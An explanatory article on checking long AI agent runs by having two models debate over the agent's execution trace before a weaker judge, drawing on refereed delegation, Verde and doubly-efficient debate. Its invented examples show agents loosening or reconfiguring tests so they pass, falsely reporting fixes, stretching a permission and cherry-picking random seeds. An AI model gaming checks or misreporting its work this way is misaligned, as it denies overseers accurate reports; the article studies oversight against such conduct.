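# Overseeing long AI agent runs by debate over their execution traces

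## What are debate and execution traces, and why combine them?

Debate over execution traces is a proposed way of checking the work of AI agents. An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools such as a shell, a browser or an API (a programming interface to another service), and its execution trace is the log of what it did. Two AI models argue about a trace before a judge. One defends the agent's work, the other attacks it, and both must cite specific log entries. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads only the disputed entries. Debate as a safety method dates from 2018 and software logging is much older, but combining them is new and mostly untried.

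### An agent and its trace

A chatbot stops after answering a question, while an agent runs in a loop. A program called the harness sends the model the instruction and everything that has happened so far. The model replies with a tool call, such as a shell command. The harness executes the command and appends the result to the text, which the model reads before choosing its next call. This continues until the model writes a final report or reaches a limit. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of the field by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), also includes in its definition of an agent that people check on it much less often than it acts.

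A run is everything from the instruction to the final report, and the trace divides it into events. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing how well models judge agents' work, uses much the same scheme. Its traces are ordered lists of messages, tool calls and tool outputs, and each step is one call to the model or a tool. Here is a short, invented trace.

| Event | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | Invoice totals in yen come out wrong. Fix the code. Do not change the tests. |
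| 2 | Tool call | Shell: run the test suite |
| 3 | Result | 41 tests pass, 1 fails (expected 1200, got 1200.4) |
| 4 | Tool call | Shell: edit the failing test so that it accepts any total within 1 yen, then run the suite again |
| 5 | Result | 42 tests pass |
| 6 | Final report | I corrected the rounding of yen totals. All 42 tests pass. |

Event 4 would make a reader suspicious, but nothing in the final report would. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested this situation in a simulated support desk by taking correct scripted runs, altering one step, and looking at the cases where the reply to the customer stayed the same. A model that saw only the request and the reply flagged these faulty runs no more often than clean ones, as expected, since it had no evidence of the fault. A judge instructed to check each step flagged all of the faulty runs and none of 100 clean ones. That perfect score deserves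 little weight because it comes from one artificial testbed and two small models. But the first model's failure hardly depends on the testbed, because when a fault doesn't affect the reply, any evidence of it has to be in the log.

### The oversight problem

A person can read six events in a minute, but a long run can contain thousands, and whoever delegated the work probably wanted to spend that time on something else. Even a judge who reads every line of the trace can miss the bad one if the agent writes better code than the judge does. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

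Measurements on traces show both difficulties. *FormalJudge* (2026) gave model judges of four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, traces, half of them deceptive, from agents of the same four sizes. The judges' accuracy fell as the agents grew, and the small judges did worse than the large ones. The models came from the 2024 Qwen-2.5 family, so the accuracy levels are dated, but the trends may still hold. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), the accuracy of existing methods for finding the critical step of a failed run dropped from 35–50% on short traces to below 15% on long ones.

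Software developers who use coding agents currently oversee them through a changing set of ad hoc habits, according to the study *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). This oversight starts when the developer configures the agent and continues through planning and verification. Another option is to have a model read the trace. The benchmark *WeaveBench* (2026), which sets agents long computer tasks, uses GPT-5.5 as a judge and gives it tools to open the agent's files and examine the trace over many turns. A co-author spot-checked every verdict. This is a good deal better than reading the final report, but the judge has no opponent to point out what it overlooked.

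The best-known measure of how long agents' tasks have become comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. When METR first published the measure in 2025, it estimated that this length doubled about every seven months. Growth has since been faster, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models did worse where the work called for judgment. For example, METR's staff found that none of the new evaluations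 designed by models were useful.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's figures on real assignments from its own researchers. In October 2026, agents finished 46% of the assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, without human intervention. For assignments of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These are a company's estimates about its own product. The article also says that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction, which is an everyday example of the oversight problem.

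These numbers shouldn't be given much weight, because they count human hours, which can differ greatly from an agent's running time or the number of events in its trace. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's site, argues from company data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that agents can do. Even if the sceptics are right, agents now sometimes complete jobs of several hours, and people don't want to read the log of every one.

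### Debate as a method of oversight

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) started from the ways people can train an AI. People can demonstrate a task if they can do it themselves. If they can't, they may still recognize a good result, as with the paper's example of a robot doing a backflip. For harder tasks, they need help to tell good results from bad. The paper suggested getting that help from a second AI with an incentive to find flaws in the first AI's work. Since an alleged flaw may itself be wrong, the first AI can reply, and the two continue in turn.

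In the basic game, both models see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The reward is zero-sum, so anything that raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. The paper's example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge sees one line of argument, in which each debater looks for the other's weakest point, rather than a full list of reasons for and against every destination. If both play well, that line is evidence about all the arguments they left out. In an idealised mathematical version, where the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge is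 a fast algorithm, the game can settle far harder questions than the judge could check alone.

Debate depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question, and they give reasons it might not. For instance, a judge who already believes a falsehood may keep believing it whatever the debaters argue. Debaters choose their own answers, and may choose the same one, so that neither is forced to lie. A debater can even argue that the question is too hard to settle, if it can justify that. The game is mainly a way to train models, and after training one could use the opening answer without running the debate.

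The passage in the paper most relevant to traces is about questions too big to show to a judge, such as one about a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky. The debaters reveal small pieces of the picture as they argue, on one condition: "Debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie." Two people can argue about a coin flip forever if nobody uncovers the coin. In the paper's own experiment, programs debated by revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit. In an informal version for people, with a photo of a cat or a dog, each debater could reveal only one pixel in the whole game. This restricted them less than it seems, because if Alice states the colour of a pixel and Bob doesn't use his own pixel to contradict her, he has effectively conceded.

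Later experiments used text instead of pixels. In the usual set-up, as Michael (2024) describes it in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't, and they can show the judge certified quotes from it. A cited event in a trace would serve the same purpose as a certified quote, as long as neither debater can alter the log.

In AI research, "debate" can also mean that several models discuss a question in rounds and take a majority vote to reach a better answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes this from debate before a judge. Participants in such a discussion may all settle on the same mistake, which Syed and colleagues list among the risks of agents that work as peers. Debate as oversight is meant to give one participant a reason to keep objecting. Some methods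 combine features of both. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the weaker judge but has the two experts look for the truth together, and compares this with debate between fixed opposing positions.

The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) introduced. One model argues for an answer without an opponent, and the judge may ask it questions. In the original form, the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues object that this can make consultancy look artificially bad, because a model may argue poorly for an answer it would never have given. They prefer open consultancy, in which a proposer defends its own solution. Their debates add a critic that reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. The critic is the only difference between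 the two conditions, which seems to make the test fairer.

Open consultancy is also close to how people already use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in a consultancy. An agent's final report fits this description well, because the agent that did the work gives the only account of it.

### From answers to runs

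For AI systems that act in the world, the 2018 paper proposed holding one debate per action during training. A run of several thousand actions would then need several thousand debates, each about what to do next. A debate over a trace instead uses the paper's method for questions too large to show the judge in full. It takes place after the run is over, and the debaters reveal pieces of the trace as they would reveal pieces of the giant picture.

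A dispute over a trace is about what happened, unlike the dispute over Bali and Alaska, where a judge can weigh each reason no matter who offers it. The judge can't work out independently whether the agent edited the test file, and has to rely on the log. Many such disputes should be quick to settle, since the judge can check whether event 4 contains an edit to the test. But the condition about revealed context now applies to the trace, and better debaters can't fix a log that is wrong or has a gap at the crucial moment.

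Length also changes the critic's job. In a debate about a short answer, the judge can see the whole answer, and the critic mostly has to explain what is wrong with it. In a long trace, the critic first has to find the fault among thousands of events that are probably fine. A judge short of time can't do that search, so we might hope that a critic helps most with long traces, though it could also fail to find the fault.

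The agent has already acted by the time its trace is debated. Syed and colleagues note that someone can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, while an agent working in a financial account or a clinical workflow may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before a person notices. A verdict after the run won't restore a deleted database, but it can inform decisions about whether to accept the work, what reward to give the agent, or what needs repair.

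The debaters also need a definite question. "Was this a good run?" is too vague because it doesn't separate whether the agent succeeded at the task, whether it stayed within its instructions, and whether its final report is true. In the invoice example, the agent failed the task, since the code still returns 1200.4, and it broke its instructions by changing a test. Its report is half true, since 42 tests do pass but the agent didn't correct the rounding. If the agent had reported that it couldn't fix the rounding and had loosened the test instead, the report would have been true, but the agent would still have failed the task and broken its instructions. An agent that repaired the code properly but tidied up a test along the way would have succeeded at the task while breaking its instructions.

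These questions are worth separating because a trace answers some better than others. It works best for checking whether the agent followed instructions, at least where the instructions are clear, because a debater can cite both the instruction and the forbidden action as events. A debater can also compare a claim in the final report with the event it describes. A trace is less useful for judging whether the agent succeeded. Whether the code is right depends on the code itself, and the log helps only if somebody ran a suitable check and the result was recorded. Even then, a check can pass for the wrong reason, as in event 5.

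### How much of this anyone has tried

No published experiment seems to have tested the whole scheme, in which two opposed debaters argue about a long agent run, must cite its trace, and face a judge weaker than they are. On agent traces, researchers have mostly tested judges and fault-finders that work without an opponent, as in *WeaveBench* and *TRAJDEBUG*. The closest work is probably *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (2025), which takes the log of a group of agents that reached a wrong answer. For each of several steps, a model argues that the error happened there, and a final judge weighs the arguments. The arguments compete only over where the error happened, because the run is already known to have failed.

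The debate experiments use material other than execution traces. Elasky and colleagues worked with single-turn code and logic problems, where the judge sees the whole answer, though their companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, lists long-horizon agentic work as part of the long-term motivation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains models through debate, but on problems whose answers the experimenters could check. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring. In *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, by Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026), debaters defend competing answers before a judge rather than debating an agent's execution trace. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) mentions autonomous software engineering among the reasons for wanting oversight, but its contribution is a theoretical protocol.

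The debates most like a dispute over a trace may be those about detective stories. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two models accuse different suspects, and both must argue about past events from the same fixed text. The instructions forbid them to invent facts. Unlike a detective story, which has a complete text and a known culprit, an agent's run may lack both a complete log and a known answer.

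## How can checking one step settle a dispute about thousands?

The hope that a judge can decide correctly about a whole run by reading only a few entries comes from theoretical computer science, where researchers have proved results of this kind about computer programs. An agent's run differs from a program in ways that make these results less applicable.

### Finding a step where two servers disagree

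Suppose a client with a cheap laptop pays a server to run a long computation and can't check the answer. The client could pay a second server, from an unrelated company, to do the same work. If the answers match, the client accepts them. If they differ, at least one server is wrong, and the client has to find out which without redoing the computation.

Computer scientists call this refereed delegation of computation. Feige and Kilian studied such contests in 1997, purely as theory, with two competing provers that had unlimited computing power. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum designed a protocol for cloud servers in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011). The client gets the right answer as long as one server is honest, even without knowing which one, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation*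 (2013), describes a prototype called Quin that handles Windows programs. *Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the approach to a client judging the quality of AI models whose inner workings it can't see.

*VerSum*, by van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, explains why Quin's search works. Both servers start in the same state (everything the program holds in memory at a given moment) and finish in different ones, so there must be some step before which they agree and after which they don't. The client asks both servers for their state halfway through. If the states match, the client searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half.

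Take a program of 1,048,576 steps, which is 2 multiplied by itself 20 times, and suppose one server makes an error at step 700,001.

| Round | Client asks for the state after step | Do the servers agree? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Yes | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | No | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Yes | 131,072 |
| 4 | 720,896 | No | 65,536 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 19 | 700,002 | No | 2 |
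| 20 | 700,001 | No | 1 |

After 20 halvings, the servers agree about the state after step 700,000 and disagree about the next one. The client executes step 700,001 itself and sees which server is wrong. A program twice as long would need only one more round. Any step that leads from an agreed state to two different results proves that one server made an error, even if the faulty server's states match the correct ones again for a while.

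The honest server doesn't know where the other one went wrong. The client finds the place just by comparing their answers, and nobody has to understand the error. But the program must be deterministic, meaning that the same state always leads to the same next state. Otherwise two honest servers could disagree.

### Why a server can't change its story

A program's memory can run to gigabytes, so during the search the servers send hashes of their states instead of the full states. A hash is a short string that a fixed formula computes from a piece of data. SHA-256, a common formula, gives 256 bits however large the data is, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same result.

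The hashes also stop a server from changing its account in response to the questions. Without them, the faulty server could agree about step 700,000 during the search and later present a different memory for that step, one from which its false result follows. Because it sent a hash during the search, any memory it presents later must match that hash, which is the same as the honest server's.

To check a single step, the client needs only the few memory cells that the step uses. Quin therefore arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, which hashes the cells, then hashes groups of those hashes together, and so on up to a single hash at the top. A server can prove what one cell contained by sending the cell and the hashes that connect it to the top. If hashes are combined in pairs and the memory has 1,048,576 cells, the server sends 20 hashes along with the cell.

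A commitment proves only that a server hasn't changed the state it committed to. That state may still be false, and the client detects this by executing the disputed step. Similarly, hashes that protect a log against later editing don't prove that its entries were true when they were written.

### Verde: from a training run to one operator

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) applies refereed delegation to neural network training. A client gives the same training job to two providers, and if their final models differ, a referee with little computing power settles the dispute in two phases.

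In the first phase, the referee looks for the training step at which the providers diverged. Because hashes are short, each provider can send the hashes of up to about a hundred saved states at once, which takes fewer rounds than repeatedly halving the run. The referee picks out the first pair that differs. The providers then rerun only the stretch between that state and the one before it, saving states more often, and repeat the process until one training step is left. With 20 saved states at each level, they rerun less than 6% of the training. With 100, they rerun less than 1.1%, but the storage for a model of 8 billion parameters grows from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

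One training step is still too much work for a weak referee, so the second phase narrows the dispute to a single operator, such as one matrix multiplication. The providers send a hash for each operator in the step, and the referee again finds the first difference. These hashes must combine into the hash that the provider sent in the first phase, so neither provider can change its account between phases. If the providers disagree about which operator belongs at that point, the referee looks it up in the client's model, and if they disagree about an input, the referee checks where the input came from. Neither check requires computing anything beyond hashes. The referee runs the operator only if the providers agree about everything except its output, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

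Much of the work went into making the training repeatable. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different graphics processors add in different orders. Two honest providers could therefore produce different models. Arun and colleagues wrote operators that always add in the same order. These slowed a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters by roughly 60% on one type of processor, and made its training take more than four times as long on a smaller one. They work only on a single processor and at one level of numerical precision. Even so, the method takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof of correctness, which takes at least 10,000 times as much as running the program.

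If both providers are dishonest, the referee will expose one and accept the other's wrong result. Arun and colleagues therefore want providers who are unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults, such as those caused by renting the same data centre.

### The same search as a debate

Irving and colleagues used halving in the original debate paper, with counting primes as an example. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100. There are actually 25, because she has included 91, which is 7 times 13. Bob disputes the total, so Alice splits it into 15 up to 50 and 11 above. Bob disputes the 11, so she splits that into 6 from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100, and Bob disputes the 5. They continue until only 91 is left, so the judge only has to check some addition and test whether one number is prime. If Alice had given the right total, she could have defended every part of it.

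Bob has a harder job than the honest server in refereed delegation, where the client found the error by comparing two sets of answers. Bob has to know which half is wrong.

In theory, debate can solve every problem in a class called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, though the calculation may take astronomically long. One example is playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns. A judge working alone can answer only questions it can work out quickly. If one AI supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can settle any question whose evidence it can check quickly. With as many objections and replies as the question needs, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues called this an analogy and didn't expect practical learning algorithms to reach that level.

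They also explained how to stop a debater from retreating from one objection to another. In their example, Alice says that the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. By saying "first", she has accepted everything before it, so she can't move to an earlier page when Bob defends the lemma. The two then narrow the dispute to one inference, which a judge might be able to check without knowing the field. The authors expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

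### How much work an honest debater has to do

The 2018 theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real model has. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) wanted the honest debater to do little more work than the task itself takes, and the judge to do much less. The name "doubly-efficient" refers to these two requirements.

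They also wanted to cover tasks that depend on human judgement. In their model, a program can query an oracle, a black box that returns answers without showing how it reached them. The oracle can represent a person's opinion, but also search results, sensor readings or API outputs, which makes the model look much like an agent. Cryptographers have methods that let a single untrusted machine prove to a weak checker that it ran a program correctly, but these need a mathematically precise definition of the whole computation, so they fail in general once the program consults an oracle. Adding a second machine that argues the opposite side makes efficient checking possible again.

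In the simplest protocol, Alice writes down every step of the computation. Bob either accepts it or points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a task of T steps, each debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T. The judge's time grows in proportion to l log T, where l is the length of one question to the oracle. The number of questions the judge must ask a human doesn't grow with T. An honest Bob wins if Alice is wrong, and an honest Alice wins against Bob, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

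In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted the bits that the judge must read. They describe a computation as a circuit of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. For a circuit of 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to learn which gate Bob means and 3 for its output and two inputs. The 20 appears again because picking one place out of 1,048,576 takes 20 yes-or-no choices, whether Bob makes them all at once or the client makes them one by one. The count comes from a mathematical model with all-powerful debaters, so it isn't an estimate of a person's time.

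The 2023 paper has a second protocol for questions that people don't always answer the same way. Its example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and says there is a 75% chance that a human would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

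The number of ratings in this protocol depends on K, which measures how much the final result can change when the probabilities of the human answers change slightly. If K stays small, the judge needs a fixed number of ratings however long the task is. If the result is sensitive to every judgement, K can grow as fast as T and the advantage disappears. The fixed number can still be large: with K equal to 1, the formula in the published protocol gives about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The constants in that formula were probably chosen to make the proof easy, and a version of the proof for a computer proof-checker uses different ones.

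The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that Alice has to write out an argument so complete that a person with enough time could check all of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a program. Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

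A debate that narrows to the disputed point avoids most of that writing. In the same paper's example, the critic says that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input, and the coder traces the function to show that it doesn't. The critic then disputes one line of the trace, a call to a library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system uses a different version. The judge can settle that by looking up which version it uses, without understanding the rest of the pull request. With this approach, however, a dishonest debater may use an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can feasibly locate. The paper's protocol is meant to reduce that risk.

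### What happens when the program is an agent

An agent's trace is similar to the list of steps that Alice has to write, and even more similar to the records in *VerSum*, which log each function call with its arguments and each result returned. In one example, a function F calls two others, gets back 22 and 6, and returns 28. The record doesn't show how F combined the numbers. If two servers disagree about what F did next, the client reruns F, supplies the recorded results of the calls F had already made, and sees what F does.

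One could try the same with an agent by giving the model the trace up to event 3 and checking whether it produces event 4. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an honest rerun may produce a different command. Arun and colleagues say their method, which uses repeatable operators, extends to running a finished model. If the model ran on operators like these and the harness saved the random numbers, someone could repeat the model's part of the run exactly. This would prove that the model issued the command that loosened the invoice test, but it wouldn't show whether the model should have done so.

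Some steps in an agent's run are harder to repeat than others. A judge with a saved copy of the code can rerun the tests, but a website may have changed since the run, and a user may answer the same question differently the second time. For events like these, the judge has to trust the recorded result. Refereed delegation didn't need a trusted record, because the client could execute the disputed step.

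An agent can also use randomness to mislead without taking any single bad step. Irving and colleagues warned that halving fails for simulations with random noise, because a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely. An agent could do something similar by running an experiment with 30 different random seeds and reporting only the best result. Each run would pass inspection, so the critic would have to point out that the agent ran 30 and reported only one.

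A bigger loss, I think, is the automatic search.

The two servers each ran the program, so the client could find an error by comparing their answers. Two debaters who read the same log have no separate runs to compare. Having a second agent repeat the task wouldn't help, because the two agents might open different files first, and that difference wouldn't show that either had made an error. The critic therefore has to find the fault by reading the log. If it misses the fault, the proposer wins, just as the 2023 protocol accepts Alice's output when Bob raises no objection. Two debaters built on the same model may also miss the same faults, much as two providers in the same data centre may share faults.

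Once a critic has found something, the judge can settle many claims about a run by checking one event. The critic can refute a claim that the agent never touched the production database by citing one command that did, and the proposer can refute a claim that the agent never ran the tests by citing one event in which it did. Totals can be checked in the same way as the count of primes. Suppose an agent answered 4,096 customer emails and reported that it promised a refund in 31 of them. If the critic thinks the number is wrong, 12 halvings narrow the dispute to a single email, which the judge reads.

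For claims like these, part of the guarantee still holds. If the log is accurate and covers the relevant events, and the judge reads the cited event correctly, then a critic who has found the fault wins, no matter how long the run was or how well the proposer argues. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody seems to have proved it for agents or tested it on them.

A program can't determine whether an action was acceptable by executing the step. In the theory, the judge asks the oracle, whose answer is correct by definition. The people who would fill that role make mistakes, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open in 2023 what happens when the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

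The judge may also have to read too much. One step of an ordinary program depends on a few cells of memory, but an agent's action can depend on everything in its context. Deleting a folder may be fine because the user asked for it 2,000 events earlier, or wrong because the user withdrew the request 500 events later. The judge's time in doubly-efficient debate grows with l, the length of one question. If a fair question about one action must include most of the trace, l is nearly as long as the trace and the judge saves almost no time. In practice, the debaters would have to cite the few earlier events that matter, and the judge would depend on the critic to notice any the proposer left out.

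A trace also lacks the argument that Alice has to supply. In the caffeine example, she quotes each study to show why she included it. A trace shows that the agent edited a file, but it may contain no reason to believe that the edit was correct. After the run, the proposer could write such reasons for every event, but this would be a lot of work for thousands of events. Writing them only for the events that the critic challenges would be less work, but then the proof for doubly-efficient debate no longer applies, and obfuscated arguments become possible again.

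Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that one should rely on an opponent, because debate requires two models of equal ability, at least one of them truthful, which they say may not be realistic. They show that a single prover is enough for robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. The judge can spot-check the answers. If the result can tolerate errors in 1% of all the answers, the judge needs to check on the order of a hundred, however long the computation is.

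If an agent sorts 10,000 documents by topic, random checks may be enough oversight, because a few misfiled documents will hardly change the summary statistics. But if one of 10,000 events deletes a customer database, a random sample of 100 events has only a 1% chance of including it. A critic that reads the whole trace could cite that event directly, if it recognizes the deletion as a fault.

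## How would a debate over an agent's trace proceed?

A debate over a trace needs rules about who argues what, which evidence counts and how much the judge may look at. The protocol below combines published parts, most of them designed for other purposes, and has not been tested as a whole.

1. Whoever delegated the task fixes the question and the rules that applied to the run.
2. The harness closes the trace, and nobody may change it afterwards.
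3. The proposer answers the question with a few claims and gives the numbers of the events that support them.
4. The critic disputes one claim, citing the events that contradict it and any rule they break.
5. Software compares every citation, from either side, with the trace.
6. The debaters reply in turn, and each reply has to narrow the dispute.
7. The judge opens the cited events together with the ones just before and after them.
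8. The judge writes a short explanation, names a winner and states a confidence.

In an invented example, a web shop stamps each order with a date, and one of its tests fails because an order placed just after midnight in Tokyo gets the previous day's date. The developer asks a coding agent to make the test pass "without editing any tests, and that includes everything in the tests folder". The trace has 4,096 events. In the last one, the agent reports that the test passes and that only source files changed.

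### Fixing the question and the trace

The question for this debate is whether the agent broke the instruction about tests. The developer could instead ask whether the agent's final report is true. However, at event 214 the agent also updated the build configuration, which the developer had allowed. A build configuration isn't a source file, so the report is false. A critic could win a debate about the report by citing that harmless edit, and the developer still wouldn't know whether the agent had tampered with the tests.

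The question also has to stay the same once the debate starts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge's prompt bases the verdict on the original answer from Alice, the proposer. She wins if it is correct, and otherwise her opponent wins. Without such a rule, a proposer could correct its answer halfway through and win with the new one. In a trace debate, this means the proposer has to defend what the agent actually did.

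Someone must also settle in advance what counts as breaking a rule. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) did this for *ScopeBench*, which tests whether agents assigned to probe a computer system for weaknesses stay within the limits of the assignment. For each task, they listed what was forbidden, any exceptions, and the sentence in the agent's instructions behind each prohibition. The judge gets this list, which is withheld from the agent. They also decided that a forbidden request counts as a violation even if the target refuses it, but that thinking about making one does not. Without such a ruling, if the shop's agent had tried to edit a test and got a "permission denied" error, the debaters could spend the whole debate on whether a failed attempt is an edit.

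Closing the trace resembles a proposal in *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) for recording the evidence behind an AI system's decisions. The name stands for "Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence" and doesn't refer specifically to execution traces. Under this proposal, nobody can overwrite a stored record, and corrections are added as new revisions linked to the old one. An execution trace needs the same protection, partly because the debaters refer to events by number. If someone deleted event 100 and renumbered the rest, every existing citation of a later event would point to the wrong place.

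### The exchange

The proposer opens by claiming that the agent corrected the order code and edited no tests. It cites edits at events 1,604 and 3,318 as evidence for the first claim. It has no event to cite for the second, since no single event can show that something never happened.

The critic disputes the second claim. It cites the shell command in event 2,730, which changes the time zone in `tests/settings.toml` from Tokyo to UTC, and the sentence in event 1 that puts the tests folder off limits. In UTC, the test no longer covers the case that failed, so it can pass even if the code is still wrong.

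The proposer doesn't deny the edit but argues that the file is configuration, and it quotes the developer's message at event 213: "Yes, you can change the configuration." The critic answers with event 212, where the agent had asked, "The build configuration names a Python version that isn't installed. Can I change it?" The developer had agreed only to that change.

The dispute began with the whole run and is now only about what "the configuration" means in one message. By arguing that the change was permitted, the proposer accepted that event 2,730 changed a file in the tests folder, and it can't deny this later. A debater who could reopen settled points could keep the judge reading indefinitely. Irving and colleagues made a debater name the first mistake in a proof for the same reason.

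The critic had to cite both an event and a rule, as the judge must in *ScopeBench*. To report a violation, that judge must give the number of at least one call, the clause it broke and a short reason based on the evidence. One of the benchmark's tasks shows why the clause matters. The agent may try to read a restricted support ticket, but it mustn't change who owns the ticket. It can attempt either with a single web request, and the two requests look rather similar in a log, so the judge needs the instructions to tell which one is a violation.

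The call numbers let other people check the verdict. Five human annotators marked forbidden calls in 100 runs, and a majority of them found a violation in 74. In 70 of those 74, the judge cited at least one call that three or more annotators had also marked. The judge worked without debaters, though, so a critic arguing to win might not cite calls as accurately.

In *CourtGuard*, by Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), an attacker and a defender cite clauses from policy documents to argue about whether a chatbot's response is safe, and a judge scores the threat. Each debate concerns a single response, so there is no trace to cite. Software picks the clauses closest in meaning to the response. Choosing passages from a trace this way would be risky. The developer's message at event 213, for example, doesn't mention tests or time zones, so software might not connect it with the command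 at event 2,730. The debaters should be free to choose their own passages.

The number of events the critic must cite depends on the accusation. One is enough to show a forbidden edit, because a run breaks a rule if any of its actions does. *trajectory-judge* lists other faults that take more evidence. If an agent refunds a different amount from the one authorised, the critic must cite both the authorisation and the refund. If an agent issues a refund without checking eligibility, the critic can cite the refund but not the missing check, which isn't an event.

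### Checking the citations

The check in step 5 comes from the debates about stories that the judge hasn't read. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had the debaters put their quotations in tags. A program looked for an exact match in the story, ignoring case and punctuation, and labelled each quotation as verified or unverified. The researchers told the judge to trust only the verified ones. They point out that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which it was right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues gave their debaters and judges a similar tool in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024).

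Quotes from a log need a stricter check than quotes from a story. If the checking program removes punctuation, `status == 0` and `status != 0` become identical, although they mean opposite things, so the program should compare every character. It should also search only the event that the debater cites, because a line such as "all tests passed" may appear in dozens of events, some of them from before the disputed edit.

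The judge should never see quotations that fail the check. Khan and colleagues left them in the debate with a warning label, and their model judges sometimes accepted them anyway.

### When a genuine quotation misleads

The proposer's quotation from event 213 would pass any of these checks, because the developer did write those words. An exact match proves only that the text is in the log, and the software cannot detect that the words referred to a different file.

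The judge needs to see each command as well as its output. If an agent runs a command that only prints "all tests passed", the log shows the phrase as a tool result even though no test ran.

Step 7 deals with both problems by showing the judge more than the debater quoted. The *ScopeBench* judge can open a call together with its neighbours. In this protocol, the judge does so for every citation, even if the other debater doesn't ask. When the judge opens event 213 with one event on each side, it sees the question at event 212, so the quotation would have failed even without the critic's reply. It also sees event 214, where the agent used the permission to edit the build configuration.

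Neighbouring events don't help when the important context is far away. If the developer had really allowed changes to the test settings at event 213 but withdrawn the permission at event 1,900, the judge would need the critic to cite the later message.

In 2024, at least, debaters often missed passages like this. Khan and colleagues read all the debates that their human judges had decided wrongly. In 67% of them, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. Often the debater didn't use a passage in the story that clearly proved its point or refuted its opponent.

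In consultancy, where no opponent could supply a missing passage, the model with the wrong answer often quoted only what seemed to support that answer. The judge failed to get the model to reveal the important evidence in 74% of the wrongly decided cases. In debate, the second debater at least has a reason to look for what the first one left out.

### What the judge reads

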